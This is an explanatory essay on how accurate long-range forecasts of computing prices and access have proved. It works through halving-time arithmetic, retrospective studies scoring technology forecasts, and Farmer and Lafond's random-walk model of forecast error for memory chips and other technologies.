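# Accuracy of long-range forecasts about the cost and accessibility of computing

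## What do forecasts of computing cost and access claim?

Forecasts of computing cost predict what computer hardware, or work done on it, will cost at some future date, and forecasts of access predict who will be able to use it. Engineers, economists, companies and government bodies have made both for about sixty years, and people use them to plan. A laboratory that could order a machine now or in three years wants to know what its money will buy later. A government worried about some dangerous computation wants to know how long it will stay too expensive for most people. Such forecasts count as long-range if they are made at least ten years ahead, the threshold used in Muehlhauser's (2019) review of past forecasting exercises, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

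Most forecasters either extend a past trend or ask experts for their judgement, but what they forecast varies more than how they do it. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) defines technology forecasting to include predicting the invention of a device, its timing, its performance and its "rate of diffusion". Both a projection of chip prices and a guess about which households will own a computer therefore count as forecasts, and accuracy about chip prices is little evidence that the guess about households will be right.

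### Four claims that often share a sentence

Suppose a forecaster writes in 2010, "Processors will cost a tenth as much by 2020, so county engineers will run their own flood simulations and flood losses will fall by half." This single sentence contains four predictions.

- A component claim: processors will get cheaper.
- A task claim, which the forecaster leaves unspoken: one flood simulation will get cheaper.
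- An access claim: county engineers will be able to run it.
- A result claim: flood losses will halve.

In the invented decade, the component claim proved exactly right and the other three proved false. With all prices in 2010 dollars, one simulation cost $10,000 in 2010, of which $3,000 went on processors and $7,000 on the software licence, electricity and a specialist's wages. By 2020 the processors had fallen to a tenth of their price, or $300, but the other items had risen to $9,900, so a simulation cost $10,200. A county engineer with $2,000 to spend still could not buy one. Flood losses did not change. Even the one county that won a grant for the simulation saw no improvement, because it had no river gauges to supply the data.

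A forecaster who thinks each of the four claims is 80% likely, given that the ones before it come true, should give the whole sentence about a 41% chance of being true, which is lower than most readers would guess.

Computing can also get cheaper while the price of a component rises. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Chip performance per dollar* that Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. People can also gain access without any fall in price when someone gives the technology away. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a company that releases a trained AI model's parameters spares everyone else the cost of training it.

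### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. (The legal definition in the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also counts assigning a value to such a number.) FLOP measure the amount of computation, and FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures its speed. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s does about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

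Price-performance is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. If the chip just described costs $20,000, its price-performance is 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts this quantity for the chips that developers use to train AI systems. The chart counts the purchase price but not electricity or cooling, and it uses the theoretical peak speed at 32-bit precision, where the chip stores each number in 32 binary digits. Developers now mostly train at lower precision, which is faster, so the chart may understate the speed they get per dollar.

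Inflation adjustment converts every price into the dollars of a single year. Without it, a chip that sold for $1,000 in 1990 and one that sells for $1,000 today would look equally expensive, even though $1,000 paid for far more groceries or rent in 1990. Both Epoch AI and Our World in Data use the US consumer price index, which tracks the prices households pay rather than the prices of computer equipment. Our World in Data's reason is that the index reflects what else the same money could have bought.

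A price declines exponentially when it falls by the same fraction each year, rather than by the same number of dollars. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) test such trends on 53 technologies and write the pattern as p_t = p_0 · e^(μt), where p_0 is the starting price, p_t is the price after t years and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the price falls. The logarithm of the price then follows a straight line, which is why charts of computing costs nearly always have a logarithmic scale. The halving time is how long the price takes to fall by half. When price-performance doubles every two years, the hardware cost of a fixed number of operations halves every two years, so the two descriptions are interchangeable as long as hardware is the user's main expense.

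In its popular form, Moore's law holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often restate it as a doubling of computing speed every 18 months. Neither sentence mentions money. To get a price forecast out of the transistor count one has to restate it as cost per transistor, as *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) does in order to compare chips with other technologies, and the restatement works only if the price of a whole chip does not climb as fast as the count. (Gordon Moore's own papers were more careful about cost than the popular version is.)

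A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. A program shows the model examples and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs fit the examples. Pilz and colleagues divide the path from money to performance into two conversions. Hardware converts an investment of i dollars into b = f_h(i) operations, and the training method converts those operations into performance, p = f_a(b). A forecast about a component, such as a chip, concerns only f_h. The cost of a task, such as training a model to a fixed level of performance, depends on both functions, and both improve over time.

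Their example is an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into categories. Training one to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. They report that the price-performance of AI chips doubles every two years, which accounts for a factor of four over that period. They also report that better methods halved the necessary computation every nine months, which accounts for a factor of about 40. Together these give a factor of about 160, close to the observed fall, and most of it comes from better methods. A forecast based on chip prices alone would have been about $250 for 2021.

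Training is getting cheaper only for a fixed result, such as matching last year's best model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, but the cost of training the most capable models rises 3.5-fold a year because developers put far more computation into each new one.

The model in Pilz and colleagues has an "access effect," in which more people can afford a given level of performance as its cost falls. The same improvements also raise the performance that the richest buyers can reach, so gaining access to a result does not by itself mean that a small group has caught up. They also distinguish performance, such as a score on test data, from capability, meaning the problems a model can solve in the world, which is harder to predict. They concede in a footnote that access to a great deal of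 computing does not guarantee a powerful model, since training one is also a hard engineering problem.

### From a price trend to a date

A falling price becomes a date once there is a budget to compare it with. Let C be what a task costs today, B the budget, and r the annual rate of decline in logs (Farmer and Lafond's μ with the sign reversed). After t years the task costs C · e^(−rt). It becomes affordable when that cost equals the budget:

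C · e^(−rt) = B

Divide both sides by C, take logarithms and solve for t:

**years to wait = ln(C / B) / r**

If the halving time is h years, r equals ln 2 / h, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

A task that costs $1 million becomes affordable on a $10,000 budget once its price falls by a factor of 100. If the price halves every two years, the rate r is 0.693 / 2, or 0.347, and the wait is ln(100) / r, which is 4.605 / 0.347, or 13.3 years. If the price halves every three years, r is 0.231 and the wait is 19.9 years. For someone who starts counting in October 2026, the slower decline moves the date from early 2040 to September 2046.

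| Halving time | Cost must fall 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | 19.9 years |
| 3 years | 10.0 years | 19.9 years | 29.9 years |

The wait grows in proportion to the halving time but only with the logarithm of the cost. In the example, a forecaster who assumes a halving time of two years when it is really three misses the date by 6.6 years. A forecaster who gets the halving time right but puts today's cost ten times too low misses by the same amount. The first mistake is easier to make, because a tenfold error in a current price is rather hard to overlook.

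A price that halves every two years falls by 29% a year, but r, the continuous rate of decline, is 0.347. Using the annual percentage as r gives 15.7 years, which is nearly two and a half years too long.

Taking the rate from the wrong series can cause a larger error. At the 49% yearly gain in Epoch AI's chip data, a hundredfold fall in price takes 11.5 years, or 9 to 15 years across the rate's 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the price of running AI models at a given level of performance on standard tests and found that it fell five- to tenfold a year. At that pace, a hundredfold fall takes two to three years. But this faster rate applies to what users pay for a model's answers, so a team that wants to train its own model can't use it to forecast its costs.

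*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper of December 1999 by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, asked whether an astronomer with a fixed budget should buy a computer now or wait for a faster one. It assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. On that assumption, a calculation that would take less than 26 months on a current machine finishes earliest if it starts at once, while a longer one finishes earlier if the astronomer waits. A 41.2-month calculation, for instance, finishes about three months sooner if the astronomer waits a year before buying. This problem differs from affordability because the astronomer could start today, though the calculation would be slow, whereas the formula above treats a task as out of reach until its price meets the budget.

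The formula assumes that the task stays the same, that C includes everything the buyer must pay for, and that the rate holds for the whole wait. The National Research Council cautions that extending a trend gets harder when the forces behind it change substantially. Even without such a change, yearly shocks to a price accumulate in Farmer and Lafond's model, so the error grows with the length of the forecast. A figure of "13.3 years" with no error range is a point forecast, and Farmer and Lafond call such forecasts dangerous if people take them too seriously when the uncertainty is large.

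### What makes such a forecast checkable

Muehlhauser looked for the track record of long-range forecasts and found little, in large part because of how the forecasters had worded them. One forecast in his list, from 1964, was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. He notes that it might count as true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast in his list that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

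For a forecast about computing, the wording has to settle five things: the unit, the price basis, the buyer, the date and the probability.

The unit in a cost forecast specifies whether a chip, an operation, or a finished task is getting cheaper. "Performance" also needs a definition, since Our World in Data counts operations at 32-bit precision, while Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of binary digits in each. Both use the peak speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet, but Epoch AI warns that the speed on real workloads can differ substantially.

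The price basis covers whether prices are adjusted for inflation, whether they are for buying or renting, and whether they are for a bare chip or a complete server. This choice can shift a forecast date noticeably. Epoch AI's figure is 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% in ordinary cash dollars. At those rates, a team waits 11.5 years for a hundredfold fall in price if its budget rises with inflation, and 12.4 years if its budget stays the same in cash.

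The buyer matters because different buyers pay different prices for the same chip. Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers, and an outside customer would likely pay more. A claim about access is a claim about who can buy, so terms like "small firms" or "ordinary people" need to be defined with a number.

A forecast should give a date and name a source for checking it that will still exist on that date. Muehlhauser cites a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The forecast was precise, but the two sources available for checking it disagreed substantially, and one counted people from age 15. Price indexes also have gaps. For example, the United States published no consumer price index for October 2025 because of a government shutdown.

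Forecasters most often leave out the probability. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but overconfident if they claimed 90%. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, observe that research on forecasting is effectively limited to forecasts with both a well-defined event and a numerical probability. Price forecasts can include both. Farmer and Lafond, for example, estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

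The flood forecast would pass if its author, writing today, worded it as "There is a 60% chance that by 31 December 2036 any US county can buy one run of this named flood model, at this resolution, for $2,000 or less in 2026 dollars, including computing, licence and labour, at prices open to every customer." The predicted halving of flood losses would need its own sentence and probability.

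## Are forecasts about computing more accurate than other technology forecasts?

Few past forecasters worded their claims carefully, so anyone who scores them has to decide what they meant. Three studies have compared forecasts about computing or information technology with forecasts about other technologies, and in all three the computing forecasts were more accurate. Their advantage was mostly in predicting that a technology would exist. There is much less evidence on whether forecasters correctly predicted when it would arrive, and almost none on whether they predicted what it would cost or who could use it.

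### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

The oldest of the three studies, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), checks forecasts from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. The book lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication came true on time, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. A Bell Labs summary of the study lists the other eight fields, which include aerospace, defence, materials and health.

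Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds each rated the forecasts on a five-point scale. The ratings were 1 (remarkable and had come true), 2 (good and had come true), 3 (had not happened yet), 4 (wrong) and 5 (absurd). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the hundred forecasts met that standard.

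Under this rule, a single dissenting judge can make a forecast fail. If seven judges give a forecast a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3 because it hasn't happened yet, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, unless one of the seven gives it a 1 instead. Forecasts with an obvious meaning therefore had an advantage, because judges seldom disagreed about them. Muehlhauser's example of a forecast on which the judges agreed is "Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers", which is about communication. Some of the field's lead may come from how plainly its forecasts were worded.

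The sample is also small, with a hundred forecasts across nine fields, or about eleven per field. If computers and communication had eleven, a score of 80% would mean about nine were correct. With so few forecasts, the underlying success rate could plausibly be from about 50% to nearly 100%.

Andy Hines, who runs a graduate programme in foresight at the University of Houston, was curious why Albright's judges had arrived at such a low figure, so he went through the same list himself and tried to grade it strictly. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and that another 25% had come close. The overall figure of just under half therefore survives a second grader, but counting near misses would raise it to about three quarters. (Futurists who grade their own work report higher scores: Hines gives 67% for forecasts by himself and colleagues, and the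 inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%.)

Muehlhauser did not score the list again, because he thought Albright's method reasonable enough. While Albright wanted to know why one field did so well, Muehlhauser asked whether Kahn and Wiener had known how much to trust their own list. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90–95% of the estimates in it. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations separately, for which they would have accepted odds between 1:5 and 5:1. The top of that range is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought each item on the main list likelier than that. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He finds them overconfident even if "a great likelihood" meant something like 65–90%.

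His complaint applies much less to computing. A forecaster who expects 90–95% of predictions to come true, and finds that 80% do, is only a little overconfident. But Kahn and Wiener put human hibernation on the same list of very likely innovations as the pervasive use of computers in business, so a reader in 1967 could not have told from the list which field's forecasts would be more accurate.

### Existing by a deadline and arriving on a date

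Military forecasts show a similar gap. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in the fields they knew from 0 (not true) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. The 38 forecasts about sensors, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 if a half-true forecast counts as correct, and 0.035 if it doesn't).

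These are high scores for forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead, but the test was lenient. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a fully tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in experimental use. A single $50 million prototype was enough. Kott and Perconti chose this test because how widely an army adopts a technology depends on wars and markets as well as on the technology. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". They did not count technologies that arrived but that no one on their list had predicted, which they call a profound limitation.

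*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter standard, which also required the date to be roughly right. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event came between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti, about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead met this standard, but only 14% of longer ones did. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers.

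Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, but nothing in their data explained why. Of the nine attributes they examined, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened, whether on time or not. Events came early as often as late, so adding a few years to every forecast wouldn't improve accuracy.

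Carie Mullins, a third member of that study's team, later applied the same 30% rule to long-range forecasts alone. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser worked, commissioned the research. Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) took 761 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and established the outcome of 435. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time (47 of 128), compared with 41% for demographic forecasts and 18% for economic ones. Mullins treats technology as a single category, so these figures can't be used to check whether computing forecasts are more accurate than other technology forecasts. The sample also includes forecasts by Kahn and Wiener, of which 12 out of 32 succeeded, but these cover population and the labour force as well.

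Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found no loss of accuracy at longer horizons. The scoring rule makes this result look better than it is. Thirty per cent of a longer forecast is a longer time, so the window for success is seven years wide for a 10-year forecast and 19 years wide for a 30-year one. Mullins puts the success rate of a random guess at 21% on average, but the appendix also gives the rate for each length of forecast:

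| Length of forecast | Forecasters' success rate | Success rate of a random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 34% | 13–22% |
| More than 20 years | 37% | 23–38% |

On forecasts ten years ahead, the forecasters did nearly three times as well as random guessing. Much of that advantage disappears beyond twenty years. Over the 33 years from 1967 to 2000, a random guess succeeds 35% of the time, about as often as Kahn and Wiener did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because the random-guess model assumes that every event happens within 59 years, and some of the predicted events never happened.

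Mullins also concludes that all forecasting methods beat guessing, although expert judgement succeeded only 17% of the time. The statistical test could show that a method was worse than guessing, but its failure to show this for the experts isn't evidence that they beat guessing.

### Why Muehlhauser thinks these studies teach little

When Muehlhauser reviewed this research in 2019, including the study he had commissioned, he concluded that it was hard to learn much from it. Muehlhauser gives seven reasons:

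1. Forecasters often worded long-range forecasts too vaguely for anyone to judge.
2. The information needed to check a precise forecast may be missing or unreliable.
3. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were in numbers.
4. There is usually no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll from the same year, to show how hard the forecasts were.
5. Forecasters had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate, and often nobody planned to check.
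6. Very few researchers designed their studies so that they could tell which factors made forecasts accurate.
7. Past forecasts may differ in kind from the ones people want to make now.

Vague wording is a particular problem for forecasts of access. A study by Gordon and Helmer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, included the 1964 forecast of a central data store "with wide access", which can count as true in different decades. Mullins tried to limit disputes over such words with a lexicon in which, for example, "significant" means more than 15% and "several" means four to ten, but it has no entry for "wide". A judge's definition of the word can therefore decide whether this forecast counts for or against the accuracy of computing forecasts.

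The sixth objection undermines the most practical finding in Mullins's data, that extrapolating a measured trend works better than asking experts. Extrapolations succeeded 49% of the time and expert forecasts 17%, a difference far too large to be chance. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from the same RAND study, so it is unclear from the data whether expert judgement is generally weak, or whether that study's panel was unusually bad or its questions unusually hard.

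Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, took a more favourable view in a 2022 essay, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had commissioned someone to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did fairly well and Heinlein badly, and Karnofsky argued that a record like this is no reason to dismiss long-range forecasting as hopeless. This seems right as a reply to people who think the record is bad, but it doesn't address Muehlhauser's view that the record is mostly uninformative, because the new scores have no baseline.

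### Did visible trends make computing easy to forecast?

Albright attributes the 80% to the technologies behind computers and communication, which by 1967 had visibly been getting more capable and cheaper for some time. Forecasters only had to assume that this would continue. He advises forecasters to look for similar trends today.

There is some evidence that forecasts based on measured trends are more accurate. NASA's *Outlook for Space* extrapolated such trends, and Mullins scored 19 of its 28 forecasts as successes, the best result of any document with more than a handful of forecasts. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization also used trend analysis, but only 2 of its 10 forecasts were right. Extrapolation worked when the trend continued, and forecasters don't know in advance whether it will.

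The economist John Kay argues that someone writing in 1966 who projected the historic pace of progress in materials, transport and pharmacology would have expected far more than actually happened, and he thinks the Hudson Institute made this mistake. This complicates Albright's advice, because a forecaster who followed it in 1967 would have found several promising trends and had no obvious way to tell that computing's was the one that would continue. Picking the right trend may not be enough either. Dan Luu, who reviewed futurists' predictions, found that people who applied a few big ideas to everything generally did badly, whether or not the ideas were correct. One of his examples of such an idea is "Moore's law is supremely important".

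Kay also names electronics as the only area in which extrapolation would have underestimated progress. When a field moves faster than people expect, its forecasters score better on tests that ask only whether something happened by a deadline. Suppose a forecaster in 1967 expected a certain kind of computer by 1999 and it arrived in 1985. Albright's judges could count the forecast as correct because the machine existed before the century ended. Under the 30% rule it would fail, because the machine arrived 14 years early and the rule allows less than ten. This can't be the whole explanation for computing's lead, since computing also led in the study by Fye and colleagues, who penalised early arrivals.

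It is harder to tell whether the 80% reflects skill or easy questions. Three of the four forecasts that Albright's judges rated highest concern computers or communication, and one of them is "Pervasive business use of computers". Nobody polled experts in 1967 on how likely this was, so nobody can say how much Kahn and Wiener added to what informed people already believed. Long-range forecasts can also score well in fields without falling costs. Kott and Perconti cite 18 forecasts about mental health care, made in 1981, of which 13 proved correct thirty years later. Half of those were forecasts that something would not happen, and a coin toss would have got about nine of the 18 right.

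General forecasting skill can't explain the gap between fields, because Kahn and Wiener wrote all hundred forecasts in the same book. Knowing more about computers than about medicine may not explain it either. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that expertise in the specific subject made no difference to the accuracy of American predictions from those decades. If this held for Kahn and Wiener too, either computing was more predictable or the questions about it were easier, and we can't tell from the available data how much each contributed. The distinction matters for anyone who wants to use the 80% today, because a predictable subject stays predictable for as long as its trends last, but success on easy questions is little guide to success on hard ones.

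### Which base rate to use

About 80% is a reasonable starting estimate of the probability that a named kind of computing technology will exist somewhere by a date 20 to 30 years away. Albright's figure and Kott and Perconti's 0.87 both support this estimate, even though they come from different decades and different judges. The estimate should probably be lower for a claim that informed people find surprising, since no study has measured how surprising the successful forecasts were.

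For a claim with a date, the better starting estimate is a 35% to 40% chance that the technology arrives within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of that date. For a 15-year forecast, that means within four and a half years. Fye and colleagues found a rate of 14% for forecasts beyond ten years, which is a reason to lower the estimate. They also found that computing forecasts did better than forecasts about other technologies, which supports raising it, though nobody has established by how much.

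Neither rate applies to forecasts about price or access. Kahn and Wiener's best-rated forecasts include "inexpensive" communication and "pervasive" use of computers, but they gave no price or share of businesses against which these could be checked. In the flood example, a county official could apply the 80% to the claim that a faster processor will exist, but not to claims about its price, who will run the simulation or how much flood losses will fall. The claim about flood losses deserves the most doubt, because Wise found that Americans predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technology itself. Statistical tests that extend old price series and compare the results with what buyers later paid provide better evidence about price forecasts.

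## How wrong is a falling price trend when it is extended ten or twenty years?

A forecaster who extends the price trend of computer memory ten years ahead should expect to miss the price by a factor of roughly four to seven, or to miss the date of a given price by three to four years. These figures come from Farmer and Lafond, who tested price trends mostly for more mundane technologies than computers. They extended each trend from a past year, using only the data available by then, and compared the result with the prices that followed.

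### Why errors accumulate

The traditional way to extend a trend is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of past prices and continue it. This treats an unusually expensive year as a temporary departure, after which the price returns to the line. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest price instead and let each year's change build on it:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of the price in year t, μ is its average yearly change (the drift), and n_t is that year's shock, a random number with mean zero and standard deviation K. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. The price does not tend to return to its earlier trend line, so each shock shifts it permanently.

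Suppose a component costs $100 and its price normally falls by 30% a year. A shortage leaves it at $84 after the first year instead of $70. Extending the original trend line still gives a price of $2.82 in year ten. The random walk applies the 30% annual decline to the $84 price and gives $3.39, which is 20% higher. Later shocks will push the price both up and down and partly cancel, but their combined effect tends to grow over time. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average than the fitted trend line, especially over short horizons.

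### The error formula

The forecast log price τ years ahead is the latest log price plus τ times the estimated drift, which is the average yearly change in the log price over the last m years. This average equals the total change divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last prices in the period.

The forecast can go wrong because new shocks arrive. Each year adds K² to the variance of the error, which makes K²τ after τ years. It can also go wrong because the forecaster has estimated the drift from m noisy years. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast repeats the same mistake every year for τ years, which multiplies the variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives:

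**variance of the error in the log price = K²(τ + τ²/m)**

More data shrinks the τ²/m term but not the τ term, so errors would grow with the horizon even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. In a 20-year forecast based on 20 years of yearly changes, half the error variance therefore comes from not knowing the true rate of decline.

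The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few years, so errors measured against the estimated K follow Student's t distribution, in which extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution. The difference is small with a record of 20 or 30 years, but with five yearly changes it doubles the expected square of these errors.

### What 6,391 hindcasts showed

Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from a Santa Fe Institute database of technology costs. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They forecast each technology's cost from every possible starting year to every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391 forecasts. Each forecast used only the previous five yearly changes. They chose this short window to maximize the number of forecasts they could check, and found that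 longer windows were more accurate.

A 20% forecast error is very large for milk but very small for memory chips, so Farmer and Lafond made errors comparable by dividing each one by the technology's estimated volatility. If the formula is right, the scaled errors of all 53 technologies should follow a single distribution.

Squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that the formula assumes each year's shock is independent, whereas a price that falls unusually slowly one year tends to do so again the next. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a parameter, θ, for the fraction of each year's shock that carries over into the following year. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones, within sampling error, at all 20 horizons.

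They chose θ = 0.63 because it gave the best match, which makes the agreement less impressive, although there was no guarantee that one value would fit all twenty horizons. When they estimated θ directly from the individual price series, the average was only about 0.25, and the spread of the actual errors ruled that value out. So 0.63 probably also compensates for other faults in the model. Forecasters should still use it, because it matches the size of the actual errors, whatever caused them.

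There is less evidence at longer horizons. At ten years, 26 of the 53 price series are long enough to test, and they yield 278 forecasts. At twenty years, only nine series remain, with 121 forecasts, including 54 for the price of milk in the United States and 25 for transistors or computer memory. Farmer and Lafond got much the same results when they gave every technology equal weight across the whole test, but reweighting doesn't make up for the lack of long series. Beyond 11 years, they found signs that the forecasts were too optimistic, with prices falling slightly more slowly than predicted.

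### Computer memory, ten and twenty years ahead

The price of DRAM, a computer's working memory, has a drift of −0.45 in Farmer and Lafond's data, which means it falls about 36% a year. Its volatility K is 0.38. A forecaster might use 20 yearly price changes to predict the price ten years ahead.

The central forecast is that the logarithm of memory's price will fall by 0.45 a year, or 4.5 over ten years. Since e^4.5 is about 90, memory should become about 90 times cheaper. The variance of the error is 0.38² × (10 + 100/20), or 0.38² × 15, so the standard deviation is 1.47, which is a factor of about 4.4 in price. The range within one standard deviation of the forecast runs from a 21-fold to a 390-fold fall. An error of 1.47 corresponds to about 3.3 years of progress at the normal rate.

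This calculation ignores the resemblance between neighbouring shocks and the wider tails of the t distribution. Setting θ to 0.63 corrects for the first omission and widens the range considerably:

| Forecast for memory prices | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 90-fold fall | 8,100-fold fall |
| One standard deviation, independent shocks | 21- to 390-fold | 730- to 90,000-fold |
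| The same error in years | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| One standard deviation, θ = 0.63 | 13- to 650-fold | 310- to 210,000-fold |
| The same error in years | 4.4 | 7.2 |

About a third of outcomes should fall outside a range of one standard deviation. With θ at 0.63 and the t distribution, a 95% range for the ten-year forecast runs from roughly a 1.4-fold to a 5,600-fold fall in price. A range that wide is little help in setting a budget for year ten, but it is more useful for judging whether memory will get cheaper at all.

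A longer record reduces the error, but only to a limit. If shocks are independent, the typical error at ten years is a factor of 8 for a forecast based on five yearly changes and 4.4 for one based on twenty. Even if the drift were known exactly, the error would still be a factor of 3.3.

The error of 3.3 years is also uneven, since a cautious planner has to add more time to the forecast date than an optimist may subtract. The formula for the waiting time, ln(C / B) / r, gives the date by which the price is as likely as not to have fallen far enough. Farmer and Lafond work a similar problem for solar modules, with a rival technology that costs a third as much and doesn't get cheaper on average. The modules have an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years, however volatile the rival's price is, but volatility matters to anyone who wants better than even odds. In the memory example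 with independent shocks, the chance that the price has fallen 90-fold is 16% after about seven years and four months, 50% in year 10, and 84% just after year 14.

### Fast technologies are harder to price but easier to date

The technologies that improved fastest also had the most volatile prices. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line in which volatility, K, equals 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of price decline. The line accounts for 87% of the variation in K between technologies. They knew of no reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

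The pattern affects forecasts of prices and dates differently. The table applies the simple formula to four of the technologies, using 20 yearly changes and a ten-year horizon.

| Technology | Drift | K | Central forecast | Typical error in price | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 330-fold fall | factor of 3.5 | 2.1 years |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 148-fold fall | factor of 2.5 | 1.9 years |
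| Computer memory | −0.45 | 0.38 | 90-fold fall | factor of 4.4 | 3.3 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold fall | factor of 1.8 | 5.8 years |

Of the four technologies, solar modules are the easiest to forecast by price but the hardest to forecast by the date they reach a given price. When a price falls steeply, even a large error in the forecast price makes little difference to the date when it reaches a given level. This may partly explain why dated forecasts about computers did better than others in the study by Fye and colleagues. Faster improvement reduces date errors less for technologies in general than for these four. On the fitted line, the typical date error is 3.1 years for a technology that improves as fast as memory and 3.7 years for one that improves as slowly as solar modules.

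### Would production figures improve the forecast?

A random walk forecast uses only dates and past prices. Many economists and engineers prefer to forecast from production, using a pattern that the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described in 1936. Under Wright's law, a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the number of units ever made) doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. If that's right, a government or large buyer can lower costs by ordering more, whereas under a Moore-type trend costs fall over time regardless of orders.

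*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such formulas in hindcasts on 62 technologies. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with the Moore-type trend close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past prices well but made large, erratic errors when forecasting later ones. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

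Wright's law and Moore's law perform alike because cumulative production usually grows exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by r each year, and the logarithm of cost changes by ω for each unit of that rise, then the logarithm of cost changes by ωr each year. This is the trend Moore's law describes, with an annual rate of μ = ωr. Devendra Sahal pointed out this relationship in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that it held closely in their data.

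*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates ω at −0.68 for memory, meaning that each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by about 38%. Cumulative production doubled roughly every 13 months, which corresponds to an r of 0.634. Multiplying ω by r gives a drift of −0.43, compared with a measured drift of −0.45. Wright's law leaves almost the same amount of yearly price movement unexplained as the Moore-type trend, with a volatility of 0.380 compared with 0.383.

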